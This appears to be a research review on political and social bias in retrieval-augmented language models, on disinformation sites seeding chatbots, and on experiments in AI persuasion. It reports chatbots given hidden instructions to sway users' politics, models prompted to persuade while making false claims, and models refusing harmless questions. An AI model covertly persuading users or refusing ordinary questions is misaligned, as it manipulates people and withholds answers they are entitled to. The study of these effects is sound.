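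A claim with three documents supporting it and one contradicting it scores 0.25. In one of the paper's examples, all six claims in an answer have a supporting document, so FActScore would give the answer a perfect score, even though four of the claims also have a document that contradicts them.

The labels are fairly reliable. When Gemini 3.5 Flash did the labelling, the method was right in 93% of 2,293 cases about whether a claim had conflicting evidence. Liu and colleagues examined 50 of the errors and attributed 28 of them to mistakes in the reference labels.

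The method can show where an answer is overconfident. On 100 contested questions, about 51% of the claims written by GPT-5.4 Mini had documents both for and against them, and telling the model to be balanced only reduced this to 50%. A claim that acknowledged the disagreement could have avoided the penalty, because the method counts a document as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of the claim.

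To correct an answer, a system can send the flagged claims back to the model for another attempt, or edit the text itself. Zhu and Mandivarapu's procedure edits the text by comparing triples extracted from the answer with triples extracted from the documents. If the subject of a triple does not appear in the documents, the procedure deletes the sentence containing that triple. If the subject does appear, it keeps the triple or replaces the part that disagrees. For example, if an answer priced Business Basic at $15 and the documents listed it at $7.20, the procedure would change the price to $7.20.

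On questions about Microsoft products, this procedure raised the score for how closely a small model's answers followed the documents from 3.72 to 5.00 out of 5. This is unsurprising because it removes whatever the documents do not contain. Zhu and Mandivarapu assume that the documents are correct, which is reasonable for a company's own price list but much less so for politics. If the documents on rent caps never mention landlords who sell their flats, the procedure would delete a true sentence about them. It also cannot add a subject that the answer left out.

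### A knowledge base that people can audit

All these designs depend on someone keeping the sources up to date. One approach is to keep a list of corrections outside the model, which Stanford HAI's *How Do We Fix and Update Large Language Models?* (2023) compares to a notebook in a student's back pocket. When a question touches a listed topic, the system uses the correction in place of the model's own answer. Corrections can also be made by editing the model's parameters, but many such edits can conflict with one another, while 10,000 separate notes are less likely to. The list is also easier to inspect. Systems using it were better than edited models at updating related answers, though still far from perfect. For example, if a correction gives the name of a new prime minister, the system should also change its answer about the prime minister's children.

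A more ambitious proposal is a public knowledge base that the model consults before it answers. Each claim would have its sources, a confidence rating and a dated history of changes. Where the evidence is mixed, the knowledge base would keep the competing claims, and the model would report the disagreement. New evidence could change a rating, but displacing a well-supported claim would take stronger evidence than displacing a weak one.

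This would make some kinds of bias much easier to find. A critic who thought an answer about rent caps was slanted could look up the claim behind it, see which studies the editors had relied on and propose others, which nobody can do with a model's parameters.

Ratings that protect well-supported claims also protect established errors, particularly if editors judge new claims partly by how well they fit existing ones. Someone must also decide how much weight to give a survey of economists relative to a study of tenants. Wikipedia's editors already argue about such questions, and a confidence score would not settle them. A record of changes would at least show who made each decision and when. A large knowledge base also needs constant checking, and an outdated entry with a high rating could be worse than no entry.

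### When documents contradict what the model learned

When a document is added, the model's earlier knowledge still influences the probability of each next token, as does the document, and which one prevails varies widely.

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested this with 450 factual questions, mostly about films and books. Each question came after a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. Ignorance explains some of this, since GPT-5.5 could answer only 62% of the questions without help. But it also followed the false sentence in 98.7% of the questions about the best-known subjects.

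The share of false answers fell to about 85% for Claude and 84% for GPT-5.5 when the models had answered the question earlier in the conversation. Most of the models were also harder to mislead about well-known facts. Instructions had the largest effect. When told to use only the document, all five models followed it essentially every time. When told to use their own knowledge, they still followed the document between 6% (GPT-5.5) and 71% (DeepSeek V3) of the time.

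Smaller open-weight models are less predictable. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 of them statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Larger models relied more on what they had learned, and most models did so more for countries that people often write about. A coherent passage supporting the false statement made every model more likely to accept it. Changing only the wording of the question could shift a model's reliance on its own knowledge by 80 percentage points or more, so a deployer can't assume a result from one prompt will hold for another.

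Lai and Huang (2026) found in *FutureBench* that telling a model to check each document can backfire. Their instruction told models to assess whether a passage was reliable and then either answer from it or decline. On events from before the models' training ended, GPT-5.1 adopted false answers 74.8% of the time under this instruction, compared with 42.7% under one that let it weigh the passage against its own knowledge. With true passages, its accuracy fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because it declined to answer more often.

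This seems to have happened because the instruction also gave the passage priority. On a set of recent events, giving the passage priority without a check raised the number of false answers, and adding the check lowered it in all five models tested. A different instruction warned of misleading passages and put the model's own knowledge first. It restored 82.5% to 98.9% of the correct answers that the checking instruction had displaced on older events, and it barely affected the use of true passages.

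Putting the model's own knowledge first protects well against a false document, but it makes it harder to correct a slant with documents. If the model learned a government's account of an event in training, this approach protects that account too. Learned knowledge also can't help much with events after training. The six models adopted the false answer about such events 72% to 94% of the time under the ordinary instruction.

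A system can also change how it combines the documents with what the model learned in training. Context-aware decoding compares the next-token probabilities with and without the documents and exaggerates the difference, which pushes the answer toward the documents. According to *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026), this helps when the documents conflict with the model's knowledge but causes errors when they agree. The paper adds a component that predicts whether there is a conflict and chooses the decoding method accordingly.

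The documents may also contradict one another, as they should if the system has retrieved both sides of a dispute. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* and found that the models consistently favoured earlier evidence. In the rent example, A1 would come before B1 and could have more influence for that reason alone. A deployer could vary the order, or ask the question twice with the order reversed and compare the answers.

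### What the layer can repair

A knowledge layer works best when the model lacks information and uses what the layer supplies. The layer can provide the result of a recent election, arguments against a rent cap that the model tends to leave out, or a source for a claim that readers could not otherwise trace. An archive of articles deleted by Chinese censors could provide reports missing from the training text.

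An outside knowledge source helps much less if the model has the information but does not use it. A model can receive two good documents on each side and still rely on what it learned in training, or it can summarise all four accurately but describe one side in warmer language. A claim checker would pass that summary because every claim in it has support.

Supplying documents also can't make a model discuss a topic it has learned to refuse. Yang, Dong and colleagues instructed models not to refuse merely because the evidence was limited, yet Google's Gemma 4 refused seven of 210 questions in one condition, both with and without the balanced documents. Those refusals were few, but the questions were about ordinary policy disputes rather than subjects that a government restricts. Checking the answer afterwards does not help either, because a refusal contains no factual claims to correct.

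Better documents also cannot override a content filter that runs after retrieval. On DeepSeek's service, for example, a filter could stop a reply even after a search had returned results. A deployer with this problem has to change the filter or run an open-weight model on a system without one.

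## Whether outside sources reduce bias or bring in their own

When a model answers from retrieved documents, some of the bias in its answer comes from the documents and some from the model. Adding documents can therefore make a biased model fairer or a fair model more biased. Experiments have found both effects, and in one experiment the same documents produced both.

### Calculating the bias of a whole system

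In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) tried to express the bias of a retrieval system in terms of its parts. Their political test had 200 questions on disputed policies, each with a liberal and a conservative answer. The score runs from −1 (always liberal) to +1 (always conservative), so a model that picks the liberal answer 70% of the time scores 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40. They scored the retrieved documents on the same scale. In a second test, they asked the system to name a person, such as a record-breaking athlete, and measured whether it named men or women more often. The system retrieved one document for each question.

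Their equation is

*R* = *s* · *E* + *L* + ε

where *R* is the bias of the whole system, *E* the bias of the retrieved documents and *L* the bias of the model without documents. The sensitivity *s* measures how far the system moves when the documents change. The last term, ε, covers everything else, such as a document that has little to do with the question.

To test this, Kim and colleagues retrained the retriever, the small embedding model that finds the documents, to produce 20 versions with different biases for each test. They connected these to six language models. In each case, the system's bias rose roughly linearly with the retriever's. The table gives the political results for five of the models. The original retriever had a bias of −0.43.

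| Model | Alone | With the original retriever | Retrieval bias that brings the system to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 | +0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 | +0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 | +0.53 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.14 | −0.25 | +0.43 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 |

For Llama 405B, changing the retrieval bias from −0.43 to +0.04 moved the system's bias from −0.47 to zero. Both changed by 0.47, so the sensitivity is about 1. With neutral documents (*E* = 0), the same linear relationship gives a system bias of −0.04.

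But the model's own bias is −0.81, so ε must be about +0.77, which is far too large to treat as noise. Most of this bias seems to disappear as soon as the model has any document to work from, perhaps partly because the prompt instructed it to choose the best answer "based on the CONTEXT". The straight line is useful, but a deployer has to measure where it lies, because the biases of the model and the retriever alone aren't enough to predict it.

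### When a tilted retriever can offset the model

Setting *R* to zero gives the retrieval bias that would cancel the model's tilt:

*E* = −(*L* + ε)/*s*

With most of the models, a neutral retriever would leave the system leaning left, and one that favours conservative documents would balance it. Similarly, all six models named men more often than women, and the system reached zero gender bias only when the retriever favoured documents about women, with a bias between 0.32 and 0.38. A retriever with 109 million parameters could offset the bias of a model with 405 billion.

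The method fails if the documents have too little influence on the model. *E* cannot go above 1, so no retriever can bring the system to zero if *L* + ε is larger in magnitude than *s*. Suppose *s* is 0.2 and *L* + ε is −0.5. Reaching zero would require a retrieval bias of 2.5, and even a retriever that found only conservative documents would leave the system at 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. Kim and colleagues found this problem in Qwen 2 7B, which had a strong political lean and very low sensitivity.

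Picking at random among the three or eight closest documents did not help either, because nearly all of them leaned the same way. Retraining the retriever worked better and reduced accuracy only slightly. On standard search tests, the retrievers that balanced the political answers scored between 0.481 and 0.526, compared with 0.526 for the original.

This approach has practical problems. The right tilt differs from model to model, so a deployer that switches models has to find it again, and the sensitivity may also change with the wording of the prompt. Kim and colleagues corrected gender and politics separately, while a real system would need to correct both at once. The labels are also uncertain. A language model judged each document's leaning, and in a check on 100 political documents it agreed with human judges 60% of the time, though the humans agreed with one another only 64%.

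A more basic objection is that users who open the sources will find them slanted, even if the answers balance out across many questions. If a system needs a retrieval bias of +0.40 and every document leans one way or the other, 70% of its documents will be conservative. A score of zero also means only that the system chose each side equally often. Like a quota for each side, this measure suits disputes about values better than questions of fact.

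### Choosing documents by their leaning

In *ReFaRAG*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues got the same control without any retraining. They kept liberal and conservative documents in separate collections, found the best match in each, and chose between the two with a fixed probability. For example, drawing 70% of documents from the conservative collection sets the retrieval bias at 0.70 − 0.30 = +0.40. The bias of all four models again varied linearly with the retrieval bias.

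They also tested an ordinary retriever on a collection with equal numbers of liberal and conservative documents. By their measure, this reduced the left lean of two models and increased it in the other two. But a refusal scores zero, and two of the models refused most questions when they had no documents. The last column below corrects for this by dividing each score by the share of questions the model answered.

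| Model | Bias score, without → with documents | Refusals, without → with | Bias among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.74 → −0.33 | 0% → 0% | −0.74 → −0.33 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.83 → −0.40 | 0% → 0% | −0.83 → −0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.22 → −0.355 | 73.5% → 0.5% | −0.83 → −0.36 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.145 → −0.20 | 85.5% → 8% | −1.00 → −0.22 |

Without documents, Gemma answered only 29 of the 200 questions, and its score implies that it chose the liberal answer every time. With documents, it answered 184, and about 61% of those answers were liberal. The documents made all four models' answers less one-sided, but they also led two models to give liberal or conservative answers to questions they had mostly declined.

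Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model may treat the document as evidence of the user's views, or that the added text may weaken the caution it learned in training. Documents can therefore override some learned refusals, at least the mild tendency to avoid taking sides in ordinary policy disputes. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the model should take sides in such disputes.

Real systems usually supply several documents. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, extends the method by giving each position in the list its own weight. The system's predicted bias is then approximately the weighted sum of the biases at each position. The researchers estimated the weights for four open models by varying the documents and recording the answers. The weights predicted the bias of untested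 arrangements in 17 of 24 settings, so the linear relationship holds less reliably with several documents than with one. Each position mattered less as the list grew longer, and some had negative weights, meaning that a conservative document there was associated with slightly more liberal answers.

The system then picks the most relevant documents it can while keeping the predicted bias below a set limit. This substantially reduced bias in most settings. According to the paper, a system that refused every question would score zero for bias, so a deployer should also check the share of questions answered.

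### Documents that contain stereotypes

The clearest evidence that documents can add bias comes from Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*. They collected 64,142 sentences from research on stereotypes, in pairs such as "women don't know how to drive" and the same sentence about men. They then gave 16 models questions from BBQ, a social bias benchmark. Each question came with ten sentences retrieved from a stereotyped collection, an anti-stereotyped one, or both.

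The table shows results for English questions about gender where the right answer is "unknown". Each figure is the percentage of answers that followed the stereotype minus the percentage that went against it.

| Model | No documents | Stereotyped | Both | Anti-stereotyped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.16 | 14.53 | 11.31 | 4.51 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 5.65 | 14.68 | 6.80 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | −0.45 | 12.21 | 5.80 | 0.79 |
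| o4-mini | 2.12 | 9.67 | 7.24 | 4.81 |

The stereotyped sentences raised the bias scores of all 16 models, including ones that had almost no bias without documents. A model that scores low when tested alone may therefore still show bias in a product that adds documents. The increase was much smaller when the question itself contained the answer.

The effect also appeared in other languages. Averaged over five models, the stereotyped collection raised the gender score from 8.96 to 31.76 in Chinese and from 1.50 to 11.22 in Japanese. Japanese questions about age were an exception, with the score falling slightly from an already high 24.64. The Chinese and Japanese sentences were machine-translated from English, which sometimes lost the stereotype's nuances, so a collection written in those languages might give different results.

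Adding more documents did not always increase bias. For three models tested in more detail, the bias score rose sharply with the first three sentences, then levelled off or fell beyond five, probably because later sentences were less relevant to the question.

Zhang and colleagues also tried several remedies. Adding worked examples of unbiased answers to the prompt made GPT-3.5 worse, raising its score with stereotyped sentences from 14.53 to 25.20. Having a model first rewrite the sentences as a neutral summary lowered the scores of all four models tested, to 6.38 for GPT-3.5. Preference training with DPO, which the paper recommends, also helped, but it lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's score only slightly, from 24.01 to 21.68. The summaries lowered that score to 18.30, still above the 10.02 the model scored without documents. Reducing bias in the documents seems more promising than prompting the model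 to avoid repeating it.

### Why ordinary documents sometimes help

Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, got the opposite result with ordinary text. They gave Llama 3 8B five passages of about 250 words from either Wikipedia or a general collection of web pages. The model then had to fill a gap in a sentence with a stereotyped or an anti-stereotyped word. The bias score was

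max(0, log *P*(stereotyped word) − log *P*(anti-stereotyped word))

and its average fell from 2.72 without documents to 2.33 with Wikipedia and 2.31 with web pages. If the logarithms are natural, a sentence with a score of 2.72 has a stereotyped word about 15 times as probable as the alternative, and one with a score of 2.31 about ten times. So the model still clearly preferred stereotypes. The score fell for nine of ten kinds of bias and rose for the tenth, social and economic status.

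The benefit disappeared when the model had to reason step by step before answering, and retrieval instead raised the average from 2.77 to 3.41 with Wikipedia and 3.53 with web pages. Many current systems reason before they reply, but the test used a small 2024 model prompted to reason, not one trained to do so. Results for a second model, Mistral 7B, were mixed on the same sentences. Its score for age fell from 1.34 to 0.96 with Wikipedia, while its score for disability rose from 1.64 to 2.22.

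Parihar and Cheng think that varied text interrupts the model's stereotyped associations. That is possible, but they did not compare the passages with unrelated text of the same length, so the passages may only have distracted the model.

Differences between the two studies probably explain most of their disagreement. Zhang and colleagues used single sentences written to express a stereotype, which is close to a worst case. Most passages from Wikipedia or the web don't address stereotypes such as the idea that women can't drive. The model's initial bias matters too, because answers tend to move toward the bias of the documents. In Kim and colleagues' political results, with the same retriever and a document bias of −0.43, Llama 405B improved from −0.81 to −0.47, while Gemma 2 9B worsened from −0.14 to −0.25. A slanted collection is therefore a greater risk for a deployer whose model is fairly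 balanced than for one whose model is strongly biased.

### Disputed treatments for COVID-19

Medical sources can carry a viewpoint as well. In *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis*, Salari, Delfino and colleagues (2026) collected 1,117 articles about COVID-19. Some promoted treatments that health regulators had not approved, such as hydroxychloroquine, and others followed accepted medical standards. The researchers used factor analysis to group the articles by which words tended to occur together, and an expert labeled the groups. They then gave four models articles from six groups and measured how similar the answers were to the articles, on a scale where 1 means identical in direction.

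Average similarity in meaning rose from 0.80 without the articles to 0.87 with them for the group that promoted disputed treatments, and from 0.73 to 0.83 for articles about the pandemic's effects on mental health. It stayed at 0.78 for a group characterised by statements about research ethics and data availability.

The increase in similarity is weaker evidence than it appears. The ordinary prompt told the models to use only the articles, so some increase was almost certain. Similarity also does not show agreement, since an answer that described the case for hydroxychloroquine in order to reject it would also resemble the articles. Several of the groups, such as the one about research ethics, are hardly ideologies in the usual sense. The paper's text and table are also inconsistent about which differences are statistically significant.

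Under an ordinary prompt and without any articles, Gemini 2.0 Flash answered that trials had found no benefit from hydroxychloroquine combined with the antibiotic azithromycin. When a longer prompt described the viewpoint of the disputed articles and told the model to reflect it, Gemini wrote that the combination "has shown promise". The prompt caused this reversal, so the example is not evidence about retrieval. But a deployer could combine such a prompt with a collection of supporting articles, and users would see a false medical claim with what looked like scientific references.

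### The name of the outlet

A model that receives articles from both sides still has to decide which to cite. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, tested this with 1,340 questions about news events from 2024. For each question, five models received one passage from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet, and answered with citations. The researchers ran each question in both orders. Their index is

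(left citations − right citations) / (left citations + right citations) × 100

All five models cited the left-leaning outlets modestly more often, with scores from 4.97 for Qwen 2.5 7B to 10.64 for Qwen 2.5 14B. GPT-4o scored 9.15, meaning about 54.6% of its citations went to the left-leaning outlet and 45.4% to the right-leaning one. Conventional search methods scored between −2.84 and 1.64 on the same articles.

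Dai and colleagues then removed the outlets' names, and most of the tilt disappeared. When they swapped the names, putting a liberal outlet's name on a conservative article and vice versa, the preference largely followed the name. This is good evidence that the name has a large effect, because the articles' text was unchanged. GPT-4o identified an article's leaning 63.6% of the time from its text and 99.8% of the time from the outlet's name.

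The models might favour left-leaning outlets for their politics, or they might prefer outlets with a stronger reputation for accuracy, which the left-leaning outlets in the set might have had more often. Dai and colleagues did not separate the two explanations. Hiding the names would reduce the tilt, but it would also remove information that helps a model tell an established newspaper from an unknown website. Telling the models to be unbiased made the tilt worse in nearly all cases, even when the instruction asked them to analyse each source's bias first.

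True documents can also bias an answer if someone has selected them to favour one side. Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, studied a milder case, in which articles on the same event emphasise different facts. They paired each of 1,907 questions with three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. They had a model answer each question from one article at a time, split the answers into about 71,400 single facts, and labelled about 5,200 of these as likely to sway readers through selection or emphasis.

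When models answered from all three articles, they repeated many of these loaded facts. Llama 2 7B reproduced between 55% and 60% of those from each side. Newer and larger models did no better overall. In a comparison of eight models, loaded facts made up between 8% and 12% of the content of the answers. But there was little evidence that the models favoured one side's loaded facts over another's. The original models reproduced somewhat more from right-leaning articles than from centrist ones, but the difference was not statistically significant for any single model, and it reversed in several newer ones.

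Instructions to be neutral reduced loaded facts mostly by shortening the answers. With a brief instruction, the share of loaded facts in Qwen 2 7B's answers fell from 10.0% to 6.7%, but the share of ordinary facts it covered also fell, from 54% to 43%. Direct preference optimization (DPO) lowered the two figures to 2.4% and 21%, so the answers left out most of what the articles reported. The labels are also debatable, since human annotators agreed only moderately on which facts were loaded.

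### Who shapes the sources

If documents influence answers this much, the people who write and select them have some control over what chat services present. Wikipedia's volunteer editors are among the most influential. Their decisions about which sources count as reliable affect thousands of articles, and therefore the answers that models base on those articles. In 2017, for example, they decided that the Daily Mail was generally unreliable and should not normally be used as a reference. Editors saw this as quality control, while critics such as Sanger see the site's list of disfavoured sources as a cause of slant.

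Publishers influence which sources a chatbot can use through what they make available. OpenAI has signed licensing agreements with News Corp, Axel Springer and others that let ChatGPT draw on their journalism. A newspaper without an agreement may block AI companies from collecting its pages. The mix of sources then depends partly on which publishers and AI companies could agree on a price, and users can't easily see which newspapers are missing from an answer.

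An AI company can also own the reference work. In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, which Musk promoted as an alternative to what he considers a left-wing Wikipedia. Readers can suggest changes but cannot edit the articles. Other companies' chatbots soon began to use it. The Guardian's *Latest ChatGPT model uses Elon Musk's Grokipedia as source, tests reveal* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia nine times in answers to more than a dozen questions. It did so on fairly obscure subjects, such as the pay of an Iranian paramilitary force, but not when asked directly about better-known controversies on which Grokipedia had drawn criticism.

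Nine citations in a small test are too few to show how often this happens, and citing Grokipedia does not make an answer wrong. But a slant or an invented fact in one company's model could reach another company's users with a reference attached, and look like independent confirmation.

Some campaigns appear to publish mainly for machines to read. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, estimated in 2025 that the network was publishing at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites have few human readers and are awkward to use, so the group suspected that their real purpose is to get these claims into training text and search results.

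NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of their answers. This widely reported figure is not an estimate of what ordinary users encounter, because NewsGuard selected claims that the network was known to promote, and some of its prompts assumed that the claim was true or asked for an article based on it.

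A second test found a much smaller problem. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues asked four chatbots 13 questions and collected 416 answers. About 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, in most cases with a warning that the claim was unverified or disputed. The chatbots referred to these sites mainly when answering narrow questions that reliable outlets had barely covered. The researchers concluded that the problem came from a lack of good sources rather than successful manipulation of the models.

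That explanation is convincing for most questions, because a search on a major event returns many established outlets that a planted page has to compete with. It is less reassuring for a rumour about a small town or a new claim that no journalist has checked. A campaign can invent such claims faster than reporters can refute them, so these gaps in coverage will not close by themselves. The test was also small, covering only a few chatbots at a single point in time. The remedy it suggests is still sensible. A service could warn the user or decline to answer when it finds only unknown sites, and more reporting on neglected subjects would leave less room for planted pages.

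### Partial sources that people can inspect

All of this supports the general objection that knowledge layers replace one biased source with another and make the result look more authoritative. Angelie Kraft and Eloïse Soulier of the University of Hamburg raised this objection in a 2023 talk, *Is enhancing language models with human knowledge a good idea?* They asked whether the contents of large databases should be called "knowledge", or whether the word mainly makes the technology sound more credible. They also drew on social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how groups produce knowledge, to ask who creates these databases and how the creators' experiences and values affect the contents.

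The objection is right that no collection is neutral. A knowledge graph about housing might have a field for a building's market value but none for how long its tenants have lived there. Even if every entry were accurate, answers based on the graph would tend to describe a rent cap in terms of property values.

But people can inspect and correct a collection, unlike a model's parameters. A critic of the housing graph can list its fields, find that tenants are missing and ask the owner to add them. The owner can also compare answers with and without a source to see how it changes them, as several of these experiments did.

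This advantage depends on outsiders having access. Wikipedia publishes every edit and the arguments behind many of them, so outsiders can challenge a decision about sources. A company's private index of licensed articles gives them no comparable record, and xAI makes the final decision on Grokipedia. Even full access is less useful for finding omissions, because a missing report has no entry or edit history to check.

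## What is gained and lost when answers are adjusted

Developers, deployers and the people who choose sources can all change the slant of an answer. Experiments since 2024 show that slanted answers can change what users think or do, but the effect seems to be much smaller when the user did not set out to discuss the subject.

### Whether slanted answers change minds

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 American Democrats and Republicans discussed political decisions with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Hidden instructions made the model liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services. They showed the model a first plan, discussed it and revised it. Democrats who got the conservative model moved 5.7% of the money out of education and 2.7% out of welfare, to veterans' services and public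 safety. Republicans who got the liberal model took 6.6% out of public safety and added 5.0% to education. The three versions used similar persuasive techniques but stressed different considerations, such as citizens' safety or a fairer society.

In later, much larger studies, researchers explicitly told the models to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults across 707 issues. On average, one conversation moved opinions by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

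Support for a candidate is harder to shift. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which models generated arguments for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Support moved by 2 to 3 points out of 100, which is still more than the average political advertisement achieves, and about a third of that shift lasted a month.

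Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that conversations with AI made people up to 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. But the prompts and models that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause. A slanted chatbot could therefore mobilise one side without winning over anyone new, and an opinion survey would not detect this.

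A model can also influence people without being told to persuade them. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, gave 1,912 Americans factually accurate summaries of a 1919 strike and a 1968 student protest. Readers of GPT-4o's ordinary summaries expressed slightly more liberal opinions than readers of Wikipedia's, averaging 3.57 compared with 3.47 on a five-point scale. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), voice conversations about feminism moved people toward the view that it had not gone far enough, even when the model was given no side to argue. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original, because the summaries were more positive.

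### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In most of these experiments, researchers chose a topic and paid people to discuss it. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for their own purposes. For some voters, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their position on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Others used an unmodified chatbot and had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

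| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitudes (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly income (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The 1-point change is too small to distinguish from zero. One reason for the weak effect is that basic income never came up in conversation for 40% of the people in the hidden-persuasion group, although the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. If the instructions had no effect on those people, the effect on the other 60% was about 0.034/0.6 = 0.057, less than a sixth of the open conversation's 0.36. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. If it faded as quickly as the GPT-4o effects did, about 0.13 to 0.15 would remain after a month.

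Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. The conclusion is convincing when applied to a company that wants to slip a political message into conversations about holidays or recipes. It is less reassuring about people who ask a chatbot about politics, because they raise the subject themselves, which gives the company an opportunity it usually lacks. Someone who asks whether to cap rents will read a whole answer on the subject, whether or not it is slanted.

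### Whether knowing about the bias helps

In the budget experiment by Fisher and colleagues, just over half the people who used a biased model recognised the bias, and it influenced them about as much as those who did not recognise it. But the groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two experiments in which more than 2,500 people wrote short essays, some with biased AI suggestions for finishing their sentences. The suggestions shifted opinions by almost half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who accepted none of them. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced. A disclaimer that the AI could make mistakes did not prevent the shift in opinion.

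A more pointed warning worked better. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT argue with 2,144 Americans about economic beliefs that most academic economists reject. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's politicians. This warning reduced persuasion by 28%. The participants who saw it wrote more and argued back rather than losing interest.

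Warning people that a chatbot is biased can make them less likely to accept its false claims, but also its accurate ones. Without a warning, 34.4% of participants completely reversed their view, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strongest warning. Most of the chatbot's effect on people's views therefore remained, and the warning mostly prevented people from correcting their mistakes.

Warnings may be more effective in non-political tasks. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people who sorted items with help from a biased AI copied its errors less after a warning, although in one of the three experiments the warning helped only once they were working alone. Neither awareness nor a label removes the influence, so the content of the answer still matters, and adjusting it involves several trade-offs.

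### Balance against accuracy

The case for presenting both sides is strongest when people disagree about values. It leaves the decision to the user and keeps a company from pushing a very large number of people in the same direction. Balance may also make users more receptive, since DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants argued back more after reading that ChatGPT favoured the other party.

Presenting two sides misleads readers when one side is wrong, because they will reasonably assume the question is open. In their paper on neutrality, Fisher and colleagues turned 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, presented several viewpoints in 68.8% of its answers and avoided the question in another 16.7%. The Declaration forbids slavery and torture, and few readers would want a survey of opinions on either. But it also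 includes a right to paid holidays, which some people dispute, so at least some of those balanced answers were defensible.

Someone has to decide which questions are settled. DiGiuseppe and Robison used the consensus among academic economists, and one of the six misconceptions they corrected was about the benefits of rent control. People can be mistaken about how rent caps affect the supply of housing, but they may also support the caps because they want to protect existing tenants, which is a preference and not a factual error. An answer that treats the whole question as settled would present economists' values as findings.

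The developer decides how the model answers through its rules and rater instructions, or the deployer does through its choice of sources. Neither has special authority on a subject such as housing. It is better to attribute the judgment to a source the user can check, for example by saying that a particular survey of economists found wide agreement on housing supply. This works less well where a government controls the experts or they have barely studied the question.

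A model can give two sides equal space and still be less accurate about one of them. According to Vargiu and Nai, the models in Lin's experiments made more false claims when arguing for right-leaning candidates than for left-leaning ones. This happened in several countries, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. The cause could be the models or the material they learned from. In either case, a developer that rewards equally long and forceful arguments would also need to check the facts on each side.

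### Openness against harm

Refusals have drawbacks that a safety test may not measure. Fisher and colleagues give the example of members of a minority who ask about their rights and get no answer. A service that refuses to discuss conspiracy theories also loses a chance to correct them. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in such theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations.

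Some political requests, however, are dangerous. Fisher and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and early 2025 on 30 highly harmful ones. GPT-4o refused them all, while Llama 3.3 engaged with 30% and DeepSeek-R1 with 83%. R1 also refused many harmless questions about China, so a model can be too restrictive and too permissive at once. But the sample was small, and a reply that engages with a harmful request may still be sensible.

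Persuasion is a harder case because a model might produce similar text for a candidate's speech, which is legitimate, and for thousands of deceptive messages, which are not. Another risk is false information. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that their most persuasive combination of model, training and prompts would shift opinions by 15.9 points, but that 29.7% of its factual claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0% across their tests.

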